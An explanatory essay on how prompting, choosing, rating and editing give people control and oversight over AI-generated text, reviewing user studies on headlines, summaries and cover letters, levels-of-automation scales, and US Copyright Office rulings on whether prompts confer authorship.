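# Human control over AI-generated text: what prompting, choosing, rating and editing let people check, correct and steer

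## Five ways to control AI-written text, and what oversight needs

Human control over AI-generated text is the influence people have on what a program writes for them. They can give instructions, choose among drafts, score drafts, edit the words, or write the text themselves while the program suggests how to continue. Most of the research comes from human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. It draws on an older engineering literature about people who supervise machines, such as pilots, plant operators and the handlers of undersea robots. The practical question throughout this research is what the person supervising can do about a mistake.

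The program is a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given all the text so far, then draws one and adds it to the end. The text so far includes the prompt, meaning the instructions and material a person supplied before the writing began. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) describe such models as typically learning to predict probable next tokens, and note that text which fits a prompt well can still be nonsensical or incorrect. For example, a wrong date can read as smoothly as a correct one. The timing of a person's changes also matters, because the model builds on a change made early in the text but never receives one made after the last word.

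### Five kinds of interaction

Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, sorted these moments of intervention into a taxonomy. They searched scholarly databases for work on people and AI producing text together and found 692 papers. They kept the 106 that presented an interface, a way of working or a user study, and in which people did more than supply training data or grade finished output. Because the technology had changed so fast, they also dropped papers from before 2011, which left 70.

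They found five kinds of interaction in those papers. Several involve candidates, which are alternative texts that a model generates for the same request.

| Kind | What the person does | Type of control | Does the model respond to the person's changes? | Who starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding | Gives a prompt, keywords, a length or a style before the model writes | Generating | No | Person |
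| Selecting or rating | Picks one candidate, or scores candidates | Selecting or rating | No | Model |
| Post-editing | Changes a finished draft | Editing | No | Model |
| Interactive editing | Changes a draft, then works on the model's revision of it | Editing | Yes | Model |
| Auto-completion | Writes, and takes or ignores suggested words and sentences | Generating and editing | Yes | Person |

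Cheng and colleagues call the last kind "writing with model assistance"; auto-completion is its most familiar form.

Suppose a shop needs to tell a customer that their parcel is late and will arrive on 21 May. At some point the digits are swapped, and the model writes: "Your order is running late and will now arrive on 12 May, so you will have it before the middle of the month. We are sorry for the wait."

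A clerk can guide the model by putting the right date in the prompt and asking for two friendly sentences. This makes the model much more likely to give the right date, but it might still get it wrong. If she mistypes the date, the model will probably repeat her error. Guiding, in the strict sense, ends once the text appears.

If she selects, she might see three candidates, two with the wrong date, 12 May, and one that says the parcel will arrive "soon". She can avoid the wrong date by choosing the vague notice, but she cannot get the right date because no candidate contains it. If she rates the candidates instead, she can give the worst one a single star, but the rating does not change the text.

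With post-editing, she can type 21 over 12, but she also has to notice that "before the middle of the month" is now false and remove it herself. In interactive editing, the model rewrites what follows her correction, so that phrase may well disappear. The apology may change too, though she was happy with it, and she has new text to read. With auto-completion, she types "Your order is running late and will now arrive on" and sees "12 May" suggested in grey. She ignores it and types the right date, and the model bases its next suggestion on that date.

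The differences are large enough to study, even though they look small in a two-sentence notice. One later experiment directly compared guiding, choosing and editing, using news headlines.

### Checking, correcting and steering

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a user's ability to notice, question and intervene when output may be inappropriate or harmful, and connects the idea with the European Union's AI Act. Having a person present is therefore not enough. A person who oversees AI-written text needs to be able to check it (notice a fault), correct it (change this text) and steer (change what the model writes next). Correcting and steering are separate abilities because fixing one document does not by itself change the next one. What the model writes next may be the following sentence or, if the company trains on what its users do, the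 output of a later model.

A person can have one of these powers without the others. The clerk who gives the notice one star has checked it, and her rating may enter the data the company uses to train a later model. That could affect thousands of notices she will never read, but this customer still gets the wrong date, 12 May. A colleague who post-edits the same notice corrects the date, but the model is just as likely to swap the digits tomorrow. He steers the model only if somebody collects his edits for training. Cheng and colleagues show that possibility, for both choices and edits, as a dotted arrow from the finished text back to the model. Whether a product feeds them back this way depends on the company that runs it, and the user may have no way of knowing.

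Checking, which seems the easiest of the three, takes more than reading the text. Nobody can find the fault in the delivery notice by reading it alone. The clerk has to compare it with the carrier's record, which none of the five kinds of interaction supplies.

People can notice that an AI assistant makes errors and still leave some in their text. Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people to write a cover letter under time pressure with an assistant that suggested next sentences, and planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions. One group had watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other had watched a longer video that also explained how it works. Everyone noticed that the suggestions contained errors. Yet the group that had watched the longer video handed in letters with more grammatical errors and tended to accept flawed suggestions at a higher rate. They also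 rated the assistant easier to use.

Rismani and colleagues suspect overtrust, meaning that people who felt they understood the assistant relied on it more than they should have. This explanation is tentative, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions. An earlier pilot with eight people had found the opposite pattern, with errors in 11 per cent of the suggestions accepted by the better-informed participants, against 22 per cent for the rest. The evidence is stronger that knowing a tool makes mistakes does not ensure that people stop a particular one, since every participant had this knowledge and flawed suggestions still went into the letters. A mistake that remains when the text is sent out is called an escaped error.

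One source of such errors is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. The clerk shows it if she accepts the date 12 May without checking because the system produced it, but would have looked it up if a new colleague had told her. This happens easily if an AI summary feels like an "authority that has given you this thing", as one of Cheng and colleagues' interviewees put it.

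Anchoring, the influence of a first draft or figure on later judgments and wording, is a different problem that affects careful readers too. The draft can influence which parts the clerk changes. She may correct the date but keep the cheerful tone and the order of points, even though she would have opened with the apology if she had started from a blank page.

### Felt control

Felt control is how much influence people say they had over a text, which can differ from how much they actually had. Draxler and colleagues call the actual influence "objective control". *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) uses "sense of agency" for a writer's perception of control over the writing process, and *Vibe Interventions* (2026) adds that this feeling may depend on whether users can see their input change the result.

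If so, a tool can easily make people feel in control without giving them much control. A slider that shortens the notice immediately shows the clerk that she has influenced the text, but it leaves the date unchanged. According to *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), users may also have trouble tracking what came from them and what came from the system when AI output blends into a draft. After ten minutes of auto-completion, the clerk may believe that she typed 12 May herself.

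People's sense of owning a text is related to their actual influence over it, though. Draxler and colleagues ran two studies, with 30 and 96 people, on texts such as postcards that a model wrote on a person's behalf. The more influence participants had over the text, the more they felt they owned it. Adapting the text to their individual style made no such difference. Many participants did not consider themselves the owners of the AI's text but still did not name the AI as its author. A person's name on a text is therefore weak evidence that they felt in control of it, let alone that they were.

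### Degrees of control, from undersea robots to agents

The idea that control comes in degrees is much older than AI text generators. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms through a computer. Their report is the source of a ten-level scale of automation, which runs from the person deciding and doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without having to tell anyone.

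The best-known wording of the scale is the shorter one in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests a single one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it before the computer goes ahead. Choosing among three delivery notices is therefore level 3, and approving a single notice with a click that sends it is level 5. The clerk writes nothing in either case. At level 5 she can only approve or reject the notice, but at level 3 she can compare the candidates, and a date that differs between them may prompt her to check it.

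The same engineers said that a person and a computer share a task when both work on it at once, and trade it when one hands it over to the other. Writing the notice with auto-completion is sharing, while post-editing is trading because the computer drafts the notice before the person edits it.

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers of control-room automation who consider the human operator unreliable, and want to eliminate the operator, ironically still rely on that operator to monitor the equipment and take over when it fails. Parasuraman and colleagues make the more general point that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. The clerk who used to write notices now checks them, and practice at writing does not necessarily make her good at catching a wrong date in a fluent sentence she did not write.

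Ladders of this sort are still in use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces present-day scales of agent autonomy back to Sheridan and Verplank. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades control over text from C0, fully human, to C4, a largely autonomous pipeline. Grade C3 covers texts that AI mostly produced and that the human "mainly selected, accepted, or lightly modified". Both the clerk who clicked on the notice with 12 May and the clerk who changed two digits fall into this grade. The grade is a reasonable description of who produced the text, but the two cases are very different for the customer waiting at home.

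The problem is using one scale for several kinds of control. Sheridan and Verplank's scale measures who decides and who acts. Rating has no obvious place on it, because a rater may influence many later texts but has no say over the present one. Sheridan's later view, quoted in EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, is that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective".

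### Where the taxonomy no longer fits

Cheng and colleagues separately record the type of control, the model's response and who starts the interaction, instead of using a single ladder. But their taxonomy is dated, because it rests on papers from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their search terms also favoured summarization, translation and similar tasks. They warn that they may have missed important papers and that their five kinds might not cover every type of interaction.

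The table has no row for guidance in rounds, where a person keeps instructing the model after seeing its text. For example, a clerk reads a chat assistant's draft and replies that the date should be 21 May. She has not edited anything, so this is neither post-editing nor interactive editing. She has given an instruction, but the table's definition of guiding ends when the text appears, and she can keep instructing the model after each new version. She may also combine nearly every kind of control in the table on a two-sentence text, by asking for two shorter versions, picking one, giving it a thumbs-up, pasting it into an email and changing the greeting while the email program suggests the next words.

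Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 such conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. To protect privacy, a language model labelled the conversations and the researchers worked with the totals. By those labels, the human led and the AI assisted in 72 per cent of cases. Users most often reworked the output significantly rather than simply copying it, doing so in 46 per cent of conversations on trivial tasks and 60 per cent on consequential ones. When the conversation had run into difficulty and the user corrected a factual error by the AI, as the clerk did with her date, the outcome was productive 76.8 per cent of the time.

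At the highest stakes, where consequences are irreversible or severe, reworking fell back to 52 per cent, while the share of conversations in which people mainly asked for explanation or detail rose from 11 to 21 per cent. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. But asking for an explanation is also a way of checking, and people who do not understand a contract may be right to ask about it before changing it. If so, people may be checking more and correcting less. The data cannot show which interpretation is right, because each conversation is labelled only by its dominant mode, and changes people make after pasting the text elsewhere are not recorded.

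Those conversations also exclude Anthropic's agent products, and agents are even harder to fit into the taxonomy. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps and acts on other systems, for instance by sending the notices it writes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A collaborator can still change the agent's work directly. A consultant can comment and request changes but may be unable to edit the output. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle or needs a signature, and Feng and colleagues warn that this role risks "meaningless rubber stamping". An observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. If the log shows notices going out with the wrong date, 12 May, the observer can stop the remaining notices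 but can't use the switch to correct those that customers have already read.

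## An experiment with news headlines that compared guiding, choosing and editing

Cheng and colleagues followed their taxonomy with interviews about what people want from each kind of interaction. They hired 16 freelancers in the United States with some experience of editing or summarizing. Each first summarized six documents at home: two Reddit posts, two news articles and two government bills. The researchers then showed everyone mock-ups of all five interactions, none of which used a language model. The researchers had written the "AI" summaries themselves, and for auto-completion one of them typed suggestions into a shared document while posing as a bot. The answers therefore reflect what people expect, which may differ from how they cope with a real model's mistakes.

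Participants liked guiding because they could adjust the length and style of the summary, which also made them more willing to trust it. One noted that once the final summary appeared, "you're stuck with it". Participants expected choosing to take very little work, but they paid less attention when they only had to compare finished summaries. One participant, who would have been careful about the wording of their own summary, was not "super mentally invested" in picking one. Another expected to have to take "the least bad one". Some expected post-editing to save time, while others thought that rewriting unfamiliar prose in their own words would take as long as starting afresh. Interactive editing made people nervous because a small correction to the first sentence might change everything after it, and many found auto-completion intrusive.

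Most participants wanted at least "the final say" over the text, and Cheng and colleagues recommend that every system let people edit the result. But some participants doubted that they would use this power. One felt that changing an AI summary heavily was like "pivoting against the AI". Another would not use the tool on an unfamiliar subject because they could not tell whether the summary was right. If these people judged themselves correctly, people check less when they choose a text and correct less when they are given a finished draft, even if the software lets them do both.

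### Forty writers and twenty articles

In *Harnessing the Power of LLMs*, Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2023) tested guiding, choosing and post-editing with a working language model. Several researchers at the company Dataminr took part in both projects. The team hired 40 freelancers with experience in journalism, editing or writing to write headlines for the same 20 Yahoo News articles from June 2022. The freelancers were split into four groups of ten, each working in a different condition.

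The conditions with AI add one form of control at a time. People who only chose saw three headlines from the model and picked one. In guided choosing, the model first listed keywords from the article, the writer ticked the ones the headline should stress, and the model then wrote three headlines to choose from. Another group did the same but could also edit the headline they picked. The last group wrote headlines without AI. Nobody tried guiding or editing alone, so the experiment can measure the effect of guiding only when it is added to choosing, and the effect of editing only when it is added to both.

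Another 20 people, all experienced in reviewing or editing headlines, then ranked six headlines for each article: one from each condition, plus the published headline and one that the model had written with no human help. They considered taste, attractiveness, clarity and truth, and gave each headline a single rank from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). There were 840 headlines in all.

| Source of the headline | Headlines | Mean rank | Times ranked first | Times ranked last | Minutes spent writing 20 headlines |
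|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 200 | 3.8 | 56 | 98 | 37 |
| Choosing | 200 | 3.7 | 56 | 75 | 11 |
| Guided choosing | 200 | 3.4 | 71 | 58 | 14 |
| Guided choosing with editing | 200 | 3.4 | 70 | 58 | 33 |
| Published headline | 20 | 3.2 | 87 | 38 | – |
| Model alone | 20 | 3.2 | 70 | 37 | – |

The differences were modest, and every kind of headline ranked first and last dozens of times. Guided headlines, edited or not, and headlines from the model alone ranked significantly higher than those that people wrote alone or only chose. The model alone did not differ significantly from the two guided conditions, and being able to edit did not improve the average rank.

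Editing did take time. Ding and colleagues conclude that guiding and choosing bring the most benefit for the least time and effort, but they timed writing only from when the writer clicked on from the article. Before that point, people who only chose spent about 45 minutes reading the 20 articles, while those who could edit spent 23. With reading included, the four groups' times did not differ significantly. The gap in reading time was not significant either, so it may be due to chance. The article also stayed on screen during the writing, so the editors may have spent some of their 33 minutes of writing time reading. Reading time should be counted because headline writers check a headline by reading the article.

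### Did the headlines need people?

In the ranking by Ding and colleagues, no group of writers outranked the model, whether or not they could edit. This gives little support to their claim that, although the model does well on average, people have to fix its undesirable output. They point out that evaluators sometimes ranked the model's headlines last. This happened 37 times, but the published headlines came last 38 times, so these rankings don't show that the model's headlines need fixing more than the journalists' do.

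The averages also make the evidence in favour of the model look stronger than it is. Each group of writers produced 200 headlines, and each headline got about two rankings. The model alone produced only 20, and all 20 evaluators ranked each one. Its average is therefore based on very few headlines, and a few that happened to be good could improve it.

One result hints that this happened. People who only chose picked from headlines by the same model, presumably from the same prompt, yet their picks had a mean rank of 3.7, worse than the 3.2 for the model's own 20 headlines. Either experienced writers tended to pass over the better headlines, or those 20 were a good batch. With ten people in each group, two or three weak headline writers could also worsen the average for a whole condition.

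A bigger problem is that nobody counted factual errors. A single rank combines accuracy and appeal, so a warm, clear delivery notice with the wrong date could rank above a clumsy one with the right date. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that an invented fact can do more harm than a missing detail.

A headline's rank doesn't show whether it was marked down for an error or for another reason. The paper gives one evaluator's rankings for an article about COVID vaccination in the US Army National Guard. The evaluator put the model's headline first and the manual one last, partly because the person who wrote it had called the organization the "National Army Guard". A headline that someone had only chosen was almost the same as the model's, but it came third because it left out the word COVID, which would have helped with search engines.

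The edits are more informative than the ranks. Nine of the ten people who could edit did so, and the group changed an average of 8.5 of their 20 headlines each. Ding and colleagues describe the changes as typically minor and sort them into hedging, catering to the audience and clarifying. One writer hedged a model-written question about whether your lawn is "ruining the environment" by changing the phrase to "contributing to climate change".

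Some of the other printed edits changed more than tone. In a headline about mapping the seafloor, the writer changed the model's description of new technologies from crucial for completion to "crucial for climate change", a different claim that can only be checked against the article. Another writer clarified "the state's history" as "New Mexico history" but dropped the main verb. A fourth edit, as printed, also corrected "second change" to "second chance". The effects of such different changes could easily cancel out in an average rank. Having evaluators compare each edited headline with its draft would have been a more direct test.

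### When editing a draft helps

Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) had already made this kind of comparison with summaries in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*. Each of their 72 participants summarized ten documents, either Reddit posts or British news articles. A third wrote from scratch, a third edited drafts by the summarization model Pegasus, and a third edited summaries by the original posters or journalists. The researchers did not tell anyone where the drafts came from. Other people then rated both the drafts and the finished summaries from 1 to 7.

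| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the model's drafts | 4.65 | 4.19 |
| Quality after people edited them | 5.48 | 5.31 |
| Quality of summaries from scratch | 5.76 | 5.58 |
| Minutes per document, editing the model's draft | 2.69 | 3.49 |
| Minutes per document, from scratch | 2.73 | 4.05 |

Editing clearly improved the model's drafts, but the results were no better than summaries people wrote from scratch. For Reddit posts, summaries written from scratch were significantly better than edited drafts and took about as long. For news, the difference in quality was not significant, and editing the model's drafts looked faster, but that difference was not significant either. Editing the Reddit users' own summaries was the worst option for those posts. It took 3.29 minutes per document and the edited summaries scored 5.28 for quality, probably because many of the originals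 were badly written or contained details that were not in the post.

The two experiments' results can be reconciled, because how much editing improves a text depends on how the draft compares with what the editor could have written. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, Pegasus wrote well below the participants' level, so they had plenty to repair. In the headline experiment, the model's headlines already ranked above those people wrote without AI, so editors had less room to raise the average.

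Whether post-editing helps also depends on what the editor knows. Half of the people who summarized news said they lacked background knowledge, for instance about British politics or cricket, compared with 8 per cent of those who summarized Reddit posts. Lai and colleagues say post-editing helps in this situation, because a draft gives people a starting point when they do not fully understand the document. That may be true for writing a summary, but missing background knowledge makes a summary harder to check, since somebody who does not know the rules of cricket may not notice errors in the summary of a match.

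People also didn't edit bad drafts more than good ones. Some rewrote everything to suit their own style, while others changed very little regardless of quality. These figures come from edit distance, which measures how much the text changed. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), which studies audio description (the spoken account of what a film or video shows), points out that such measures are less informative about what editors change and why.

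One participant admitted deferring to the information in the drafts and adding nothing major. Human journalists had written those drafts, but the participant did not know this and may have suspected a machine. Still, people may well defer to any finished draft, whoever or whatever wrote it. If so, the cause is closer to anchoring than to automation bias. A few others guarded against this by writing their own summary before looking at the one supplied.

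### What newer experiments add

Both experiments are old for this field. Ding and colleagues used text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model that was state of the art in July 2022, before ChatGPT. Today's models write much better drafts, so human editing probably adds even less to average quality. The remaining errors are probably rarer and may be harder to spot, but rankings from 2022 can't confirm this.

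The most similar newer study, *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025), compares memes made by people working alone, people working with a language model, and the model alone. The model's memes scored best on average for humour, creativity and shareability. Among the top memes, however, people working alone made the funniest, and people working with the model made the most creative and shareable.

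The results for headlines faintly show the same pattern. Published headlines and those the model wrote alone had the same mean rank, but the published ones came first 87 times and the model's 70 times. The average is a good guide for someone who will publish any headline they get. An editor who needs one excellent headline cares more about the best results, and an editor who fears publishing a false one cares about the worst.

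The meme experiment had only one assisted mode, so it cannot separate the effects of guiding, choosing and editing. *AI in the Writing Process* (2025) compares student writers using a chat assistant, an editor with built-in AI, or a standard editor. Students who used the built-in AI agreed more strongly that their essay had kept their original voice than those who used the chat assistant (6.62 versus 6.10 on a seven-point scale). The two groups gave similar answers on whether the AI had replaced their writing. These answers reflect how the writing felt to students and don't show which form of help produced fewer mistakes.

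### Why felt control did not differ

Ding and colleagues had expected people who could edit to feel more in control. They asked writers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they could influence the final headlines. The average was 3.4 for the choosing group, 3.8 for the group that wrote without AI and 3.9 for both guided groups, with no significant difference. The paper's summary presents this as good news, since AI assistance did not harm the feeling of control.

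Later in the paper, the researchers are more doubtful and suspect that their question was flawed. Everybody could influence the headlines somehow, if only by picking one. Each person also saw only one condition and had nothing to compare it with, and the edits may have been too small to feel like control. The scores of the people who wrote without AI also suggest a problem with the question. These people decided every word, yet they rated their influence at 3.8 out of 5, slightly lower than people who ticked keywords did, so the question is a poor measure of control. The groups were also so small that a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

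Draxler and colleagues did find differences when the same 30 people tried every mode. Each person wrote one postcard, changed up to 30 words of a second, chose a third from three candidates and received a fourth. They felt most in control when writing, less when editing, and least when choosing or receiving a text. Those last two felt equally low in control, although people found choosing more appealing. A choice among three texts can convey only a little information, so people may have been quite accurate in feeling that it gave them little control. Because they tried all the modes, they could compare them, but they could also guess which answers the researchers expected.

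People's sense of ownership was much lower in all three AI modes than when they wrote the postcard themselves, and it did not differ significantly among the three. The chance to change 30 words therefore gave people some feeling of control but did not make them feel the postcard was theirs. Being able to rewrite the whole card might have done so. Within each mode, people who felt more in control also claimed somewhat more of the text as their own. Only six or seven of the 30 people named the AI as an author in each AI mode.

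Later research suggests that people's sense of authorship depends partly on whether they or the AI write first. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool for online mental health support, found that some people who edited the AI's replies saw themselves as proofreaders correcting its work. One participant felt most like the author when writing a reply first and then using the AI to strengthen it.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which suggesting whole paragraphs improved quality and productivity but lowered writers' satisfaction and sense of ownership, while suggesting single sentences did not improve quality. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that earlier research found people felt more ownership when they worked suggestions into the text by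 hand than when the software inserted them.

But writers may mind handing over some parts more than others. The writers in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* cared most about owning whatever they saw as their main contribution. One was happy to delegate the structure of academic writing but felt the most ownership over "sentences themselves" in creative work. People may also be willing to use AI again even if it lowers their sense of ownership. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), many participants wanted to edit AI drafts again, and they considered ownership about as important as did those who preferred to write alone.

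Presentation can also change how writing with AI feels, even when the functions stay the same. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) built three writing systems that had the same functions but looked like a conversation partner, a tool or a kind of magic. They gave each of 18 writers one version and interviewed them. The tool-like design changed where writers expected to find the controls, and the conversation partner made them think more about the ideas the AI had contributed. Writers could base their sense of ownership on style, ideas or effort, so people answering a single question about ownership may have different things in mind.

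A design can make people feel more ownership of a text while they write less of it. In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people wrote an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions, in varying order. On a seven-point scale, they felt about one point less ownership of the proposal than of the email, and 0.85 points less of the cover letter, though the different tasks may explain part of this. The half who got suggestions that imitated a sample of their own writing felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the others, although the share of AI text in their documents was about five percentage points higher. Draxler and colleagues had found no such effect of personalization, but they had only 15 people in each group.

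For oversight, it matters more whether people who feel in control also catch mistakes. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, the group that handed in more errors felt just as much in control as the group that handed in fewer. Participants said they felt strongly in control because they could ask for a suggestion when they wanted one, reject it, or delete it later. Seven of them put their own share of the letter at roughly 75 to 85 per cent. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that other writers felt in control while suggestions were shaping their ideas.

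## Prompting, and the United States Copyright Office's test of control

How much control people had over a text can decide whether they own it. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), a report by the U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyright claims, addresses how much control is enough. About half of the more than 10,000 public comments the Office had received dealt with this question. It concluded that, with the technology generally available in January 2025, even very detailed prompts do not by themselves make a user the author of what an AI system generates.

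### Why prompts were not enough

American copyright protects expression, such as a particular run of words, but leaves ideas and facts free for anyone to use. The Copyright Office therefore looked at court cases about people who had an idea and got somebody else to carry it out. In one, a nonprofit organization conceived a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but an appeals court held that this was not enough to make the organization an author. In another, a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and relabel a collection of maps. The court held that the man was the author because only "simple transcription" was left for the printer to do. People can delegate work and remain authors if the part they delegate is mechanical, but the Office thinks that a model does far more than transcribe.

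As an example, the Office asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a professional photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather, and added a long list of photographic terms. The image included the glasses and pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. Gemini also filled in everything the prompt left open, including the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

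The argument is weaker for text. Several commenters pointed out that turning words into a picture always takes some interpretation, but a prompt for text can contain the exact words the person wants. A clerk who asks for two friendly sentences about a late parcel leaves the wording to the model, but if she types both sentences herself and asks the model to fix the commas, it decides little beyond the punctuation.

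The Copyright Office does not count repeated prompting toward authorship, although many users revise their prompts dozens or hundreds of times and some commenters thought this should count. The hours spent are irrelevant because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone does not earn a copyright. The Office considers submitting a revised prompt to be "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system produces them. Accepting one of those outputs is not authorship either. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared it to walking into a gallery with an idea in mind, such as an elephant at sunset, and finding a painting that fits.

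The dice comparison fits someone who keeps submitting the same prompt, but it fits revision poorly. If the clerk replies that the apology should come first and the date should be 21 May, she makes a draft with those changes more likely. A chat model receives its previous draft with her reply, so much of that draft usually survives into the next version. After ten rounds she may have determined much of the notice. The Office could correctly answer that the wording of every sentence she never mentioned still came from the model.

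### A person's own work, before and after

The Copyright Office is more generous to people who put their own work into the system. If that work is perceptible in the output, it treats them as the authors of at least that part. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses and leaves by hand, then had an AI system turn it into a realistic picture of a cyborg. The Office registered the picture because the outline, features and leaves were still recognizable, but the registration covers only the human drawing visible in it. Another applicant gave an AI system a photograph and asked for the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result because it no longer clearly showed the photograph.

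For writers, this rule may matter more than the one on prompts, because people often paste in their own drafts. One commenter gave the example of a first-person story that the system converts to the third person. That would keep most of the author's words. A request to make the story more formal might not, and the Van Gogh decision suggests that the author could then have a narrower copyright claim or none.

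People can also get copyright protection by creatively arranging or changing a system's output. Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* combined her own text with images from the AI system Midjourney. The Office protected the text and the arrangement of text and images, but not the images. Arranging only two or three elements is generally too little. The Office judges case by case whether changes are creative enough, and protection covers only what the person added. The Office mentions editing tools such as ChatGPT's canvas, where a user can rewrite parts of a document directly or mark a passage for the model to work on. It says such tools can give people control over individual elements that prompts alone do not.

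*Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* (Ladhani, 2026) describes an example decided in the same month. Kent Kiersey generated an image from a prompt, then erased, adjusted and edited parts of it. The Office first refused to register the image, but reversed its decision after he argued that he had selected, coordinated and arranged the material.

### Elisa Shupe's novel

Elisa Shupe, a disabled US Army veteran, wrote the novel *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words* with ChatGPT and published it under the name Ellen Rae. According to *Windows into the future*, an article by three Hogan Lovells attorneys, she applied for copyright in October 2023 and the Office refused. In her January 2024 appeal, she said she had worked long hours, tailored her prompts and edited ChatGPT's responses, modifying nearly every sentence. She also argued that the refusal was discriminatory because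 ChatGPT helped her with her cognitive impairments much as a prosthetic limb helps an amputee.

That April the Office accepted her claim to the way she had selected, coordinated and arranged the AI-generated text, but not to the text itself. *Copyright Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains this kind of right with the example of an anthology, whose editor may own the order of the stories without owning any of the stories. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, says nobody may copy Shupe's book without permission. But Shupe's registration does not make her the author of any sentence in the book, so it would probably help little against someone who took a single paragraph.

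This result is odd if she did change nearly every sentence, because many of the sentences must then have contained her words. The Office may have found the changes too small to count, or it may have settled on the arrangement as the easier basis for registration. Nine months later, it accepted in its report that creative modifications can be protected in their own right, so a writer who documented such edits might now get more protection than Shupe did.

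The Copyright Office says it distinguishes between AI that helps people express themselves and AI that makes the expressive choices, and that it applies this distinction to everyone, including people with disabilities. It registered a song by the country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke. Another singer recorded the song, and an AI model turned that singer's voice into Travis's while keeping the phrasing and dynamics of the performance. People had made the expressive choices before the model was used. For Shupe's book, the model generated sentences first and she changed them afterwards.

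### Objections and court cases

The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a prompt should be enough to make someone an author if it is so detailed that the output reflects that person's original conception. The Motion Picture Association warned against permanently ruling out authorship through prompting, since future prompts may be detailed enough to supply the substance of the work.

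The Copyright Office said that better technology might one day give users enough control through prompts, but might also give them less control, for instance if systems automatically rewrite more prompts before acting on them. Today's models are much better than those of January 2025, which could mean more control or less. A model that follows long instructions more closely gives the person who writes them more control. But a better model also turns a vague one-line request into polished text, even though the user has decided very little of it.

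Some other countries give prompting more weight. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man was the author of a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court took his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments as evidence of his personal expression. The ruling is not a binding precedent in China. The relevant factors in Japanese guidelines from 2024 include the amount and content of the prompts, the number of attempts, the user's selection and any later corrections.

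American applicants have done worse, even with more prompts. Jason Allen said he had tried over 600 prompts before finding the one that made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a Midjourney picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Ladhani recounts that the Office refused to register it because typing the prompt was his "sole contribution" to the Midjourney image. He had also edited the picture in Photoshop, but the Office did not have enough evidence to judge those changes, and he would not give up his claim to the AI-generated parts. He sued in a federal court in Colorado in September 2024.

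In the better-known case, Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture that he said a computer had made autonomously. Two courts ruled against him, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Because Thaler claimed no part in generating the picture, the courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. Allen's case raises that question directly, but Thaler's is the only one of the six applications in Ladhani's July 2026 survey for which she reports a court ruling. The Office's view of prompts therefore rests mainly on comparisons with sculptors and printers.

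### How much a prompt determines

Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, offers a more exact way to describe what a prompt leaves open. For a given model and settings, a prompt x fixes a probability for every possible text y, written p(y|x). If the clerk's prompt leaves eight notices equally likely, the model's choice among them takes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of eight. When the texts are not equally likely, the average works out as

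H(Y|X=x) = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x),

which is called the entropy of the output given that prompt. Averaged over all the prompts people might write, it becomes H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the text that remains once the prompt is known.

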